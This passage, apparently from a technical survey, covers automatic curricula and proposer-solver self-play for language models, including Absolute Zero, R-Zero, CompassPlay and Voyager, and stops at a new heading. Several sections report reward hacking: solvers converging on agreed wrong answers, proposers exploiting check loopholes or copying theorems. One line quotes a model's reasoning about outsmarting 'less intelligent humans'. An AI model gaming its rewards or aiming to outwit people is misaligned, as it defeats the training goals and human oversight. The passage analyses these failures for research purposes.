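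To relabel an attempt, the agent must work out which goals it has reached. This is easy for block positions, but much harder when the goals are English sentences. Colas and colleagues used a language model for this step in an *autotelic agent*, one that generates its own goals and learns to reach them. Their agent acted in a text game set in a kitchen. After each episode of 25 steps, the model read what had happened and listed up to 10 goals that the agent had achieved, with the step at which it achieved each. These could be as simple as roasting an onion or as abstract as hiding an object. The list did not depend on which goal the agent had been pursuing.

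Even when the labels are right, relabelling can only teach the agent about things it has done by accident. If the hand never stacks three blocks, no relabelled copy will contain a tower, and the agent still has to choose goals that take it closer to building one.

### From regions to modules

SAGG-RIAC, which Adrien Baranes and Oudeyer published in 2013, applied learning progress to goals such as moving a robot's hand to a particular point. An arm with many joints can reach the same point in countless ways, but the robot needs only one good way to reach each point, so trying every movement is wasteful. SAGG-RIAC chose points to aim for and let the robot work out how to reach them. It scored each attempt by how close the hand came to the goal.

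A robot arm can aim for infinitely many points, and it will hardly ever aim for exactly the same one twice. SAGG-RIAC therefore divided the space of goals into regions and measured the robot's progress in each. It split regions where progress was uneven and had the robot practise most where progress was fastest. The robot made no progress on points beyond the arm's reach, so it soon stopped aiming for them.

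CURIOUS, which Cédric Colas and others presented in 2019, combined learning progress with relabelling. It controlled a simulated robot arm that had several types of goal, such as reaching a position, pushing a cube or stacking one cube on another. A single policy took the type of goal and the specific target as input. The agent chose a type according to its learning progress and then picked a target of that type. Because the formula used the absolute value of learning progress, the agent returned to skills it had lost when a sensor disturbance lowered its success rate. It largely ignored cubes that were out of reach.

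Both methods pool results from many goals to have enough attempts to measure progress. SAGG-RIAC's regions work when a few numbers describe a goal, but goals written as sentences have no obvious coordinates. CURIOUS needs a person to define the types of goal. Gaven and colleagues point out that fixed groups can also hide large differences between their members, and that methods using them assume practice in one group has no effect on the others.

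### Predicting progress on goals in words

Gaven and colleagues developed MAGELLAN for agents whose goals are sentences. They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text game in which an agent can pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. Each goal combines an instruction with the set of objects in the scene, giving about 20 million combinations. Most are impossible, often for reasons that aren't obvious. For example, the agent can't grow a lion without water, because it needs water to obtain plants.

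The main experiment used 25,000 of these goals and 500,000 attempts. That is an average of 20 attempts per goal, barely enough to fill two windows of 10 for each one. Testing the agent regularly on every goal would give better estimates, but a single round would take at least 25,000 extra attempts. MAGELLAN instead trains a language model to *predict* the agent's success rate from the wording of the goal. The cycle is:

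1. Choose a goal in proportion to its estimated learning progress, or sometimes at random.
2. Let the agent attempt the goal, and record 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. Use reinforcement learning to improve the agent's policy.
4. Train the predictor on the most recent goals and results.
5. Save a copy of the predictor, so that later predictions can be compared with earlier ones.

If $C_t(g)$ is the success rate that the current predictor gives for goal $g$, and $C_{t-N}(g)$ is the rate from the copy saved $N$ updates ago, the estimated progress is

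$$\widehat{LP}(g) = \lvert C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g) \rvert.$$

The predictor and the policy are separately trained versions of Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. The predictor tends to represent similar goals in similar ways, so a success with one plant also raises its estimate for other plants. The share of goals the agent picks at random falls from 100% to 20%.

Learning progress determines only which goal the agent attempts. The policy receives its reward for reaching that goal, so it earns no extra reward by failing on purpose and then "improving", the kind of trick H59 might have found.

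Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three alternatives: picking goals uniformly, keeping two windows for each goal, and keeping two windows for each of several expert-defined groups of goals. The agent reached success rates of at least 90% on every type of possible goal only with MAGELLAN or the expert groups. It learned faster with the expert groups, but they gave it a great deal of help. One group contained all the impossible goals, so the agent could discard 80% of the goals at once.

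They also measured how well each method predicted success on goals that the agent had not practised. The table gives the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

| Type of goal | Share of all goals | MAGELLAN | Windows for each goal | Windows for expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 16% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
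| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Raise a plant-eater | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Raise a meat-eater | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The method with windows for each goal has no data on a new goal, so it always predicts failure. It scores perfectly on meat-eaters because the agent that trained with it never learned to raise them. MAGELLAN comes close to the method that uses expert groups without being given the groups, although its predictions for meat-eaters are still poor.

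In another test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals during training. When the agent was partway through learning to raise meat-eaters, MAGELLAN identified similar goals in the new set for it to keep practising, and the agent learned about as well as it did with expert groups. But MAGELLAN's predictions gave no advantage if the agent was making no progress on any goal at the time of the switch, and it found a learnable goal sooner with the expert groups.

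These results are good evidence that a language model can learn which goals belong together, at least in a game whose designers built in families of related goals. They are weaker evidence about noise, because Little-Zoo is deterministic and has many impossible goals but none like the rolling block. MAGELLAN should mistake luck for progress less often than separate windows do, because its estimate for each goal draws on attempts at many similar goals, but the experiment does not test this.

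Even a perfect measure of learning progress would not distinguish worthwhile skills from trivial ones. An agent could improve steadily at stacking blocks in alphabetical order, then in reverse order, and each new skill would count as much as learning to build a bridge. Lenat's heuristics could at least rate Goldbach's conjecture below unique factorisation, and some later systems use a language model to make that kind of judgement.

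## Training a task setter against a solver

MAGELLAN chose among 25,000 goals that existed before training began. Another approach trains a *proposer*, which makes up new tasks, together with a *solver*, which attempts them. The two may be separate models or one model with two sets of instructions. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does, so the tasks can get harder as the solver improves.

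Researchers reward the proposer for tasks that the solver can nearly do. If they rewarded it every time the solver failed, it could set impossible tasks, and rewarding it for every success would let it set trivial ones.

One reason lies in how solvers learn. Many of the language models below train with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the solver attempts the same task several times. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for all the attempts, the method gives that attempt the weight

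$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A positive weight makes the solver more likely to answer that way again, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, every $r_i$ equals $\mu$ and the solver learns nothing from the task.

### Proposing a task by doing it

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) gave one agent two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice, the proposer, acts for a while and then stops. In one version, Bob has to return the world to its starting state. In the other, the world resets, and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. With the blocks, if Alice stacked a on b, Bob would have to take a off again in the first version and stack it on b himself in the second.

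If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A),$$

where $\gamma$ only sets the scale. Each episode has a maximum length. If Bob fails, $t_B$ is all the time that was left when Alice stopped. With a limit of 30 steps and $\gamma = 1$, some possible results are:

| Alice's steps | What Bob does | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
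| 4 | Finishes in 4 steps | 0 |
| 4 | Finishes in 10 steps | 6 |
| 4 | Fails (counts as 26 steps) | 22 |
| 12 | Fails (counts as 18 steps) | 6 |

Alice gets the most reward for the shortest task that Bob can't complete, which is probably just beyond Bob's current ability. In the version with resets, the task is also certain to be possible, because Alice has just done it.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in small, deterministic worlds, if neither policy can improve, Bob must be able to take the quickest route from any state to any other. If Bob were slow on some task, Alice could earn a reward by setting that task and doing it quickly, so Alice's policy could still improve.

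They tried this in a corridor with 25 positions. An Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because it rarely travelled far. The trained Alice started with short trips and moved on to longer ones. In this simple world, Bob ended up doing about as well as a learner with an ordinary form of intrinsic motivation, a bonus for visiting unfamiliar positions.

### Three other ways to keep tasks within reach

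Goal GAN, which *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced, aims for goals of intermediate difficulty. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes its set of suitable goals as

$$\{\, g : P_{\min} < P_\pi(g) < P_{\max} \,\},$$

where $P_\pi(g)$ is the probability that the current policy $\pi$ reaches goal $g$. With limits of 10% and 90%, for example, the set includes a goal that the agent reaches half the time but not one that it reaches 95% of the time. One neural network learns to tell suitable goals from unsuitable ones, and a second learns to produce goals that the first accepts. As the agent improves, goals drop out of the set and harder ones enter it, so both networks have to keep learning.

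Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, from 2011, finds new tasks by search instead of training a proposer. It searches through pairs of a new task and a change to the solver, trying the simplest pairs first. The search stops at the first pair for which the old solver can't do the new task, but the changed solver can do it and everything the old solver could do. It then starts again from the changed solver. Rechecking old tasks guards against forgetting, but the list of tasks to recheck keeps growing.

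POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues presented in 2019, keeps a collection of obstacle courses, each with its own simulated walker. It makes new courses by slightly altering existing ones and throws out any that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers. It also regularly tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there. Some of the resulting courses were too hard for the same training method starting from scratch, so skills learned on other courses seem to have helped.

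### Absolute Zero, step by step

A language model can propose a task by writing it down, without first carrying it out as Alice did. Something else must then determine whether the task makes sense and what the right answer is. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) restricted the tasks to short Python programs so that running the code could determine both.

Each task involves a program, an input and an output. Here is an invented example:

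```
def f(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]

input: [3, 9, 4]      output: 4
```

The system hides one of the three parts, which gives three types of task:

| Type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | Runs the program on the proposed input |
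| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, and a short description | A program | Runs it on the remaining examples |

In abduction, `[4, 10]` would be as correct as `[3, 9, 4]`, because the program returns 4 for both. In induction, the hidden examples stop the solver from passing with a program that just lists the answers it was given.

A single language model plays both roles. Each round of training goes as follows:

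1. The model receives a task type and several of its earlier tasks, with an instruction to write a different one. For induction, it receives an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description for it.
2. Python runs the proposed program twice. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs.
3. In its role as solver, the model attempts each task several times.
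4. Python checks the answers. A correct answer earns the solver 1.
5. The proposer receives its reward, and reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles at once.

If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The system started from one program, which returned its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without any. The "zero" means that it used no training problems from people, though the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

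### Where the reward should peak

Mathematical questions in English are harder to check by running them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, proposed a loop for such questions that rewards the proposer according to how far the solver's answers *agree*. Proposer and solver start as copies of the same model and take turns to train. If $p$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the proposer earns

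$$r = 1 - 2\left|\,p - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|,$$

less a penalty for repeating itself. The loop then keeps the questions for which $p$ is close to one half, as *Questioning the Questions* (2026) describes, and trains the solver to give the most common answer. Nothing outside the two models confirms that this answer is right.

For eight attempts at one question, the two rewards compare as follows. The last column assumes that all the wrong answers are the same.

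| Correct answers out of 8 | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Absolute Zero gives the task setter the highest reward for a task that the solver completes only once in eight attempts. Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, which is true on average because a very hard task will often produce no successes and so receive no reward. If the solver's true success rate is $q$, the average reward is $(1-q) - (1-q)^8$, which is highest when $q$ is about 26%.

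GRPO gives one reason to aim for a success rate of one half. If each answer is either right or wrong and the solver is right with probability $q$, the variance of its reward is $q(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = 1/2$. R-Zero also has a practical reason to avoid questions on which the solver's answers rarely agree. It can't tell a rare correct answer from a random one, whereas a system that checks answers by running Python can.

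The R-Zero column changes if the wrong answers differ. If one attempt is correct, four agree on one wrong answer and three agree on another, then $p$ is one half and the proposer receives the full reward of 1 instead of 0.25. It receives the same reward if no attempt is correct and the solver splits evenly between two wrong answers. A badly worded question can easily produce such a split, so the proposer is rewarded for confusing questions as well as difficult ones.

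### What the models gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of coding problems and six of mathematics. The figures are average percentages of correct answers before and after self-play:

| Model | Coding before | Coding after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
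| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |

The gains in mathematics are larger, even though every training task was about code. The 7B Coder model averaged 50.4 across code and mathematics, compared with 48.6 for the best competing model of the same size, which was trained on 57,000 curated problems.

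However, these gains look better than they are because the baselines are "base" models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. After self-play, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B averages 46.8, about the same as the 46.7 that the standard instruction-following version averages without it. Self-play may therefore be bringing out abilities that ordinary fine-tuning would also bring out.

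Training the proposer also made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7B model only as a solver and merely prompted it for new tasks, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered the average by 3 points, probably because the new tasks were less varied.

The Llama model also produced some worrying text. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight even if people no longer have to write the tasks.

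Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) later ran a slightly modified version of R-Zero for five rounds instead of three in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. On six mathematics benchmarks, the 4B model's score rose from 30.1 to 38.3, but the 8B model's rose only from 38.9 to 39.4.

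### Questions that stop changing

Dineen and colleagues traced the weak result at 8B to the questions. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's average agreement on new questions rose from 0.71 to 0.92, well above the 0.7 limit for using a question. By the fifth round, only 510 of about 8,000 questions were of suitable difficulty.

The proposer was repeating a few types of question in different words. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it didn't detect this, and neither did the standard measure of repeated phrases. The problem showed up only in measures that compared the questions' meaning or estimated how much a model could learn from them.

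Their remedy, *vocabulary dropout*, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary, with a new selection for every batch. The proposer can work around any missing word, but it can't rely on a fixed template because some of the template's words will soon be blocked. The tokens that mark the question and the answer are never blocked.

With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the 8B solver reached 43.8 instead of 39.4, and 1,408 questions in the last round were of suitable difficulty. To test the questions outside the loop, Dineen and colleagues also had another model solve them independently, kept those where the answers matched, and trained a new 4B model on each set. The model trained on questions from vocabulary dropout scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on ordinary questions, which is good evidence that the questions themselves had improved.

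The effect of vocabulary dropout depends on the size of the model. With 4B models, blocking 15% of the vocabulary raised the average score by only a point, and blocking 25% lowered it from 38.3 to 36.5. When an 8B proposer set questions for a 4B solver, vocabulary dropout lowered the solver's average by 1.4 points.

Dropout also doesn't make the answers more reliable. Between 56% and 81% of the proposer's own answers were correct in the first round, but only 32% to 39% were in the last, with or without dropout. The 8B proposer still produced about twice as many usable questions with correct answers, 325 instead of 163, because dropout increased the number of usable questions so much.

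### Filtering the tasks or checking the answers

A self-play system can keep bad tasks out of the training pool, or it can admit them and rely on the reward to limit the damage. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied these approaches separately in experiments where the solver had to predict the output of a Python program.

Their filter resembles Absolute Zero's and accepts a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward depends either on whether its answer matches the real output or on how many of its 16 attempts agree. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, where success means matching either the real output or the output the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operations, in which every valid program outputs one unambiguous whole number.

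| Filter | Solver's reward uses | Proposer's reward uses | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Real output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
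| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the tiny language. With the filter, the solver improved even when its reward measured only agreement. Without it, accuracy fell almost to zero in every Python run.

The runs failed in two ways. When the reward measured agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer on every attempt, whether or not it was right. Agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, so the worst tasks received the highest rewards. When the reward used real outputs, the pool filled up with programs whose output depended on details such as the order in which Python stored a set. These programs had several possible outputs, so comparing an answer with just one of them taught the solver nothing useful. The tiny language has no such programs, and the runs that used real outputs in it stayed near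 the starting level.

A more accurate reward for the proposer could make training collapse sooner. This happened when the proposer's reward used real outputs, the solver was rewarded for agreement, and there was no filter. Pu and colleagues think this is because the proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver could settle into a single answer more quickly.

They conclude that filtering matters more than the reward. The evidence for this is strong for Python, but the filter there also depends on an outside check, because it uses the results of running the code, just as the accurate reward does. R-Zero has no interpreter to check its questions, and its filter uses only agreement, which is what misled the solver here.

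A filter that lets through a few bad programs can also do damage that test scores don't show at first. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems held up until the percentage was much higher. At 40%, accuracy at predicting outputs had collapsed, but an average that included other kinds of test was still near its starting level.

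### A small penalty that stopped the questions

Zong and colleagues list proposers for tool use, web search, operating a computer and repairing software, some of which turn the solver's failed attempts into new tasks. One of these systems, *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), shows how sensitive a proposer can be to its reward. It trains a model both to write questions that require a search engine and to answer them.

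The proposer starts with an answer, such as "Castle Drogo", searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. To check the question, the system gives a model the pages that the proposer found and asks it to answer without searching. If the model answers correctly, the solver tries the question several times with the search engine but without those pages. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate.

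This check also had a loophole. If the proposer had found five biographies, it could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which has a clear answer only for someone who has those five pages. Lu and colleagues therefore mixed unrelated pages into the check to make such questions less likely to pass. Four extra pages worked best, while seven confused the checking model and lowered the results.

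The proposer normally received a reward of 0 for an invalid question, and the share of valid questions rose during training from almost none to about half. When Lu and colleagues then tried a penalty of −0.1 for invalid questions, the share fell towards zero. The proposer's output became more random, which made valid questions even rarer. The solver's reward alone would have made training look successful, because it kept rising while the solver practised on a fixed pool of old questions.

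Absolute Zero gives an invalid proposal a much larger penalty, −1, yet its training doesn't collapse, probably because the two systems use the reward differently. In *Search Self-play*, the reward directly multiplies the change to the proposer, so a reward of 0 changes nothing. A reward of −0.1 pushes the proposer away from what it just wrote without indicating what to write instead, and early in training almost every question has this effect. Absolute Zero first subtracts the average reward for the same role and type of task, so if all the proposals are equally bad, nothing changes.

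When training works, the proposer matters more here than it did in Absolute Zero. Training both the proposer and the solver raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on seven question-answering benchmarks from 41.5 to 49.5. Training only the solver raised it to 44.2, and training only the proposer raised it to 41.7. With an untrained proposer, the solver soon answered nearly 90% of the questions correctly, and its benchmark scores then began to fall.

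### Equal difficulty, unequal value

Two tasks can be equally hard for different reasons. A solver might fail three times out of four on one program because it involves long multiplication, and equally often on another because it involves a subtle loop. Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 0.75 for each, but only the second is much use for teaching the solver to reason about loops.

The most direct remedy is to measure what the solver learns. A method called SOAR trains a copy of the solver on a group of new tasks and rewards the proposer if the copy does better on a set of reference problems. This reward comes close to measuring true learning progress, but calculating it requires extra rounds of training each time.

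*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the same benefit without training a copy. It uses *gradients*. A gradient lists, for each of the model's parameters, how fast the model's error changes as that parameter changes, and training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Let $g$ be the gradient for a correct solution to the new task and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for the reference problems. A small step of size $\eta$ on the new task reduces the error on the reference problems by about

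$$\eta\, \langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle,$$

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This number also grows with the length of $g$, so the proposer could raise it without finding more relevant tasks. CompassPlay therefore divides by both lengths and rewards the proposer with the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

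Imagine a model with only two parameters and a reference gradient of (3, 4). The solver succeeds at each of three tasks a quarter of the time:

| Gradient of the task | Absolute Zero's reward | Product with (3, 4) | CompassPlay's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.75 | 24 | 0.96 |
| (8, 6) | 0.75 | 48 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Practising the third task changes the model as much as practising the first, but it doesn't help the model solve the reference problems. CompassPlay still filters tasks by difficulty, since a task earns this reward only if the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

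*CompassPlay* reports a comparison of the rewards in Absolute Zero's setting, with Qwen2.5 7B Coder:

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Solver and proposer, Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Solver and proposer, CompassPlay's reward | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The difficulty reward did no better in mathematics than leaving the proposer untrained, which fits the small effect that Zhao and colleagues found. CompassPlay's lead in mathematics is less certain than its lead in coding, because its three runs varied by about as much as the lead. Training CompassPlay for 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours, while 20 steps of SOAR took 109 and gave lower accuracy. But the SOAR figures come from a single run of a reimplementation, since SOAR's own code was not public.

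Other researchers have also looked for signals besides difficulty. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that R-Zero's reward measures how uncertain the solver is, not whether a question calls for a tool. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several solvers.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a proposer for the structure of the problems it writes. These are optimisation problems, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, and the reward is higher if the constraints share variables and so can't be dealt with one by one. This worked better than rewarding the solve rate. Difficulty still matters, because the system adjusts its target for structure to match problems that are currently moderately hard for the solver.

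### Outside problems return

CompassPlay's reward depends on comparing each task with a reference set. In the coding experiment, this set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, taken from a standard training collection. The proposer never sees these problems and the solver never practises on them, but they affect every reward the proposer receives, so whoever picks them also decides what counts as progress. Absolute Zero had no such set, so the two systems being compared did not have the same information.

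In a second experiment, the models proved theorems in the formal language Lean and used no outside reference solutions. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one, and CompassPlay used the gradient of the solver's own proof as the reference. The easiest way to match that gradient is to write the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the proposer's eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. With the difficulty reward, the figure was below 1%.

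The remedy was to multiply the reward by one minus the overlap in wording between the two theorems. With this change, CompassPlay solved as many theorems as training with the difficulty reward had in 150 rounds, using 40% less computing time, although each method was run only once. The starting theorems still came from an outside list of 3,323 that the solver was meant to prove.

*Search Self-play* also relies on outside material. The proposer's answers come from a list of 50,000 that Lu and colleagues drew from public training sets. By default, a 32B model checks the questions, and it is larger than most of the models being trained.

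Such material can also make the tasks more varied. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds each model produced. Without examples to start from, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12.0 kinds and GPT-5.5 produced 11.1. A proposer that drew on a whole set of 175 example tasks reached 29.1, more than the 20.0 in the examples.

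## Asking a language model what to do next

A simpler way to get new tasks is to describe the situation to an existing language model and ask it for a task, without training it to propose them. The model can express goals that are hard to write as a list of facts, such as tidying a kitchen. Its training text also includes a lot of writing about what people find useful, interesting or dull.

Learning progress alone can't separate worthwhile skills from trivial ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that formulas for interest or novelty have not solved this problem either, because agents find ways to score well on them without doing anything interesting.

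### Propose, attempt, record

Most of the systems below run some version of this loop:

```
memory = a few starting tasks, or nothing
repeat:
    situation = observe(world)
    past      = recall(memory)     # tasks that worked and tasks that failed
    task      = ask_model("What should I do next?", situation, past)
    outcome   = attempt(task)
    record(memory, task, outcome)
```

Suppose a block-stacking agent has recorded that it built a three-block tower and failed to build a six-block one. The model might then propose a four-block tower, or a bridge. The loop works even if the model's parameters never change, but the agent then depends on its memory to avoid proposing the same tower every time.

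### Voyager's curriculum

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent of this kind for Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and make tools. Players need wooden tools to mine stone, stone tools to mine iron, and iron tools to mine diamond.

To get a task, Voyager sends GPT-4 a description of the agent's possessions, surroundings, health and position, along with the tasks it has completed and failed. According to the instructions, the overall aim is to discover "as many diverse things as possible", and the next task should not be too hard. In a desert, for instance, a suitable task would be to collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task and revises it if it fails. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager asks for another task. Voyager saves working programs in a library so that later attempts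 can build on them.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents tested. It made iron tools after an average of 21 rounds, but made a diamond tool in only one of three runs. AutoGPT, which used GPT-4 to split one broad goal into subgoals, took 135 rounds to make iron tools and never made a diamond tool.

When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one, the agent discovered 93% fewer items. The order of tasks matters in a game where most items require earlier ones, so a random order is a weak baseline. More impressively, GPT-4's tasks also led to more discoveries than a hand-designed curriculum, which couldn't adapt to the agent's situation.

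GPT-4's training text probably included a lot of advice about Minecraft, so this result may not carry over to an unfamiliar world. Even in Minecraft, it sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a "copper sword", which doesn't exist in the game.

### Nine thousand goals in one kitchen

LMA3, the text-game agent of Colas and colleagues, builds new goals out of things it has already done. For the first 4,000 episodes, it picks from the goals that its relabelling step found in earlier attempts. After that, a language model receives the last attempt and up to 60 achieved goals, and combines two to four of them into a larger one. One such goal was to put together a meal on a dining chair:

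1. Fry the yellow potato.
2. Cook a red apple in the oven.
3. Place both on the dining chair.

The kitchen starts in the same state every time, so LMA3 doesn't need a policy that can adapt. It stores the shortest sequence of actions that has achieved each goal and plays several of these sequences in a row to attempt a larger goal.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. This count overstates the variety, because "grab" and "pick up" count as different even when they describe the same behaviour. The model's larger goals added only slightly to the variety, since they all involved preparing a recipe. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrow kitchen setting.

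Changing the relabelling prompt had a greater and more lasting effect. Colas and colleagues replaced its 11 simple examples, such as roasting a white onion, with more elaborate ones, such as finding out whether there was anything on the keyholder. The agent then discovered more goals, and more of them were abstract or had several parts. So a few lines written by a person can strongly influence which goals such an agent comes up with.

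### Filtering out boring tasks

OMNI combines learning progress with a language model's judgement of what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues tested it in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent would always fail.

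OMNI first gives each task $g$ a weight $w(g)$ based on the agent's recent learning progress. GPT-3 then receives a list of tasks that the agent already does well and labels the other tasks as interesting or boring. The probability of practising a task is

$$P(g) = \frac{w(g)\,m(g)}{\sum_h w(h)\,m(h)}, \qquad m(g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ is interesting} \\ 0.001 & \text{if } g \text{ is boring.} \end{cases}$$

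If the agent were improving equally fast on all 105 possible tasks and chose among them by learning progress alone, it would spend 14% of its practice on the 15 interesting ones. Correct labels from the filter would raise that share to more than 99%.

The table gives the number of tasks on which the agent reached a success rate of at least 20%:

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned |
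|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

With the filter, the agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it rarely practised them. This is probably because the harder interesting tasks require it to collect the same materials several times.

The filter worked almost as well as one with ideal labels. It also helped when the boring tasks were combinations or rewordings of interesting tasks. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise redundant tasks, but weaker evidence that it can judge which of two quite different skills is more worth having, as Lenat's heuristics tried to do for mathematical conjectures.

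In a second version, set in a simulated 3D kitchen, GPT-4 wrote new tasks instead of filtering a list, along with code to test whether each had been achieved. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, but could not yet pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. Slicing a potato seems a poor next step for an agent that can't pick up an apple. Learning progress still determined how often the agent practised each task, which made up for some of these poor suggestions. The agent learned more tasks this way than it did with random new tasks.

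### Writing the world as well as the task

However many tasks a model writes for one kitchen, they all involve the same objects. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, therefore had language models write the code for the world too. Their system keeps an archive of learned and failed tasks and works as follows:

1. It picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it.
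2. A model uses these as examples to propose a new task in English.
3. A model writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to five times.
4. A model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a simulated robot on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task it has learned.
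6. If the robot succeeds, the task goes into the archive. Otherwise, the model changes the code to make the task easier to learn. If the robot still fails after several changes, the archive records the task as a failure.

One run began with three tasks written by people. The robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected one as uninteresting. After the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. When the robot failed an obstacle course, the next course had fewer obstacles. The robot also failed to push a box on a moving platform, and later platform tasks involved no pushing.

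Faldor and colleagues then removed either the archive or the judgements of interest. Each change made the tasks less varied, as measured by how widely their descriptions and code were spread on a map that places similar texts close together. To make these longer runs practical, they skipped the training and assumed the robot would learn every task.

In shorter runs with real training, the full system also produced the most tasks that were learnable, solved and interesting. However, a language model classified which tasks were interesting, so this result partly measures agreement between two models. The system trains a separate policy for each task, and Faldor and colleagues did not test whether any policy worked on other tasks.

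### Gemini sets tasks for SIMA 2

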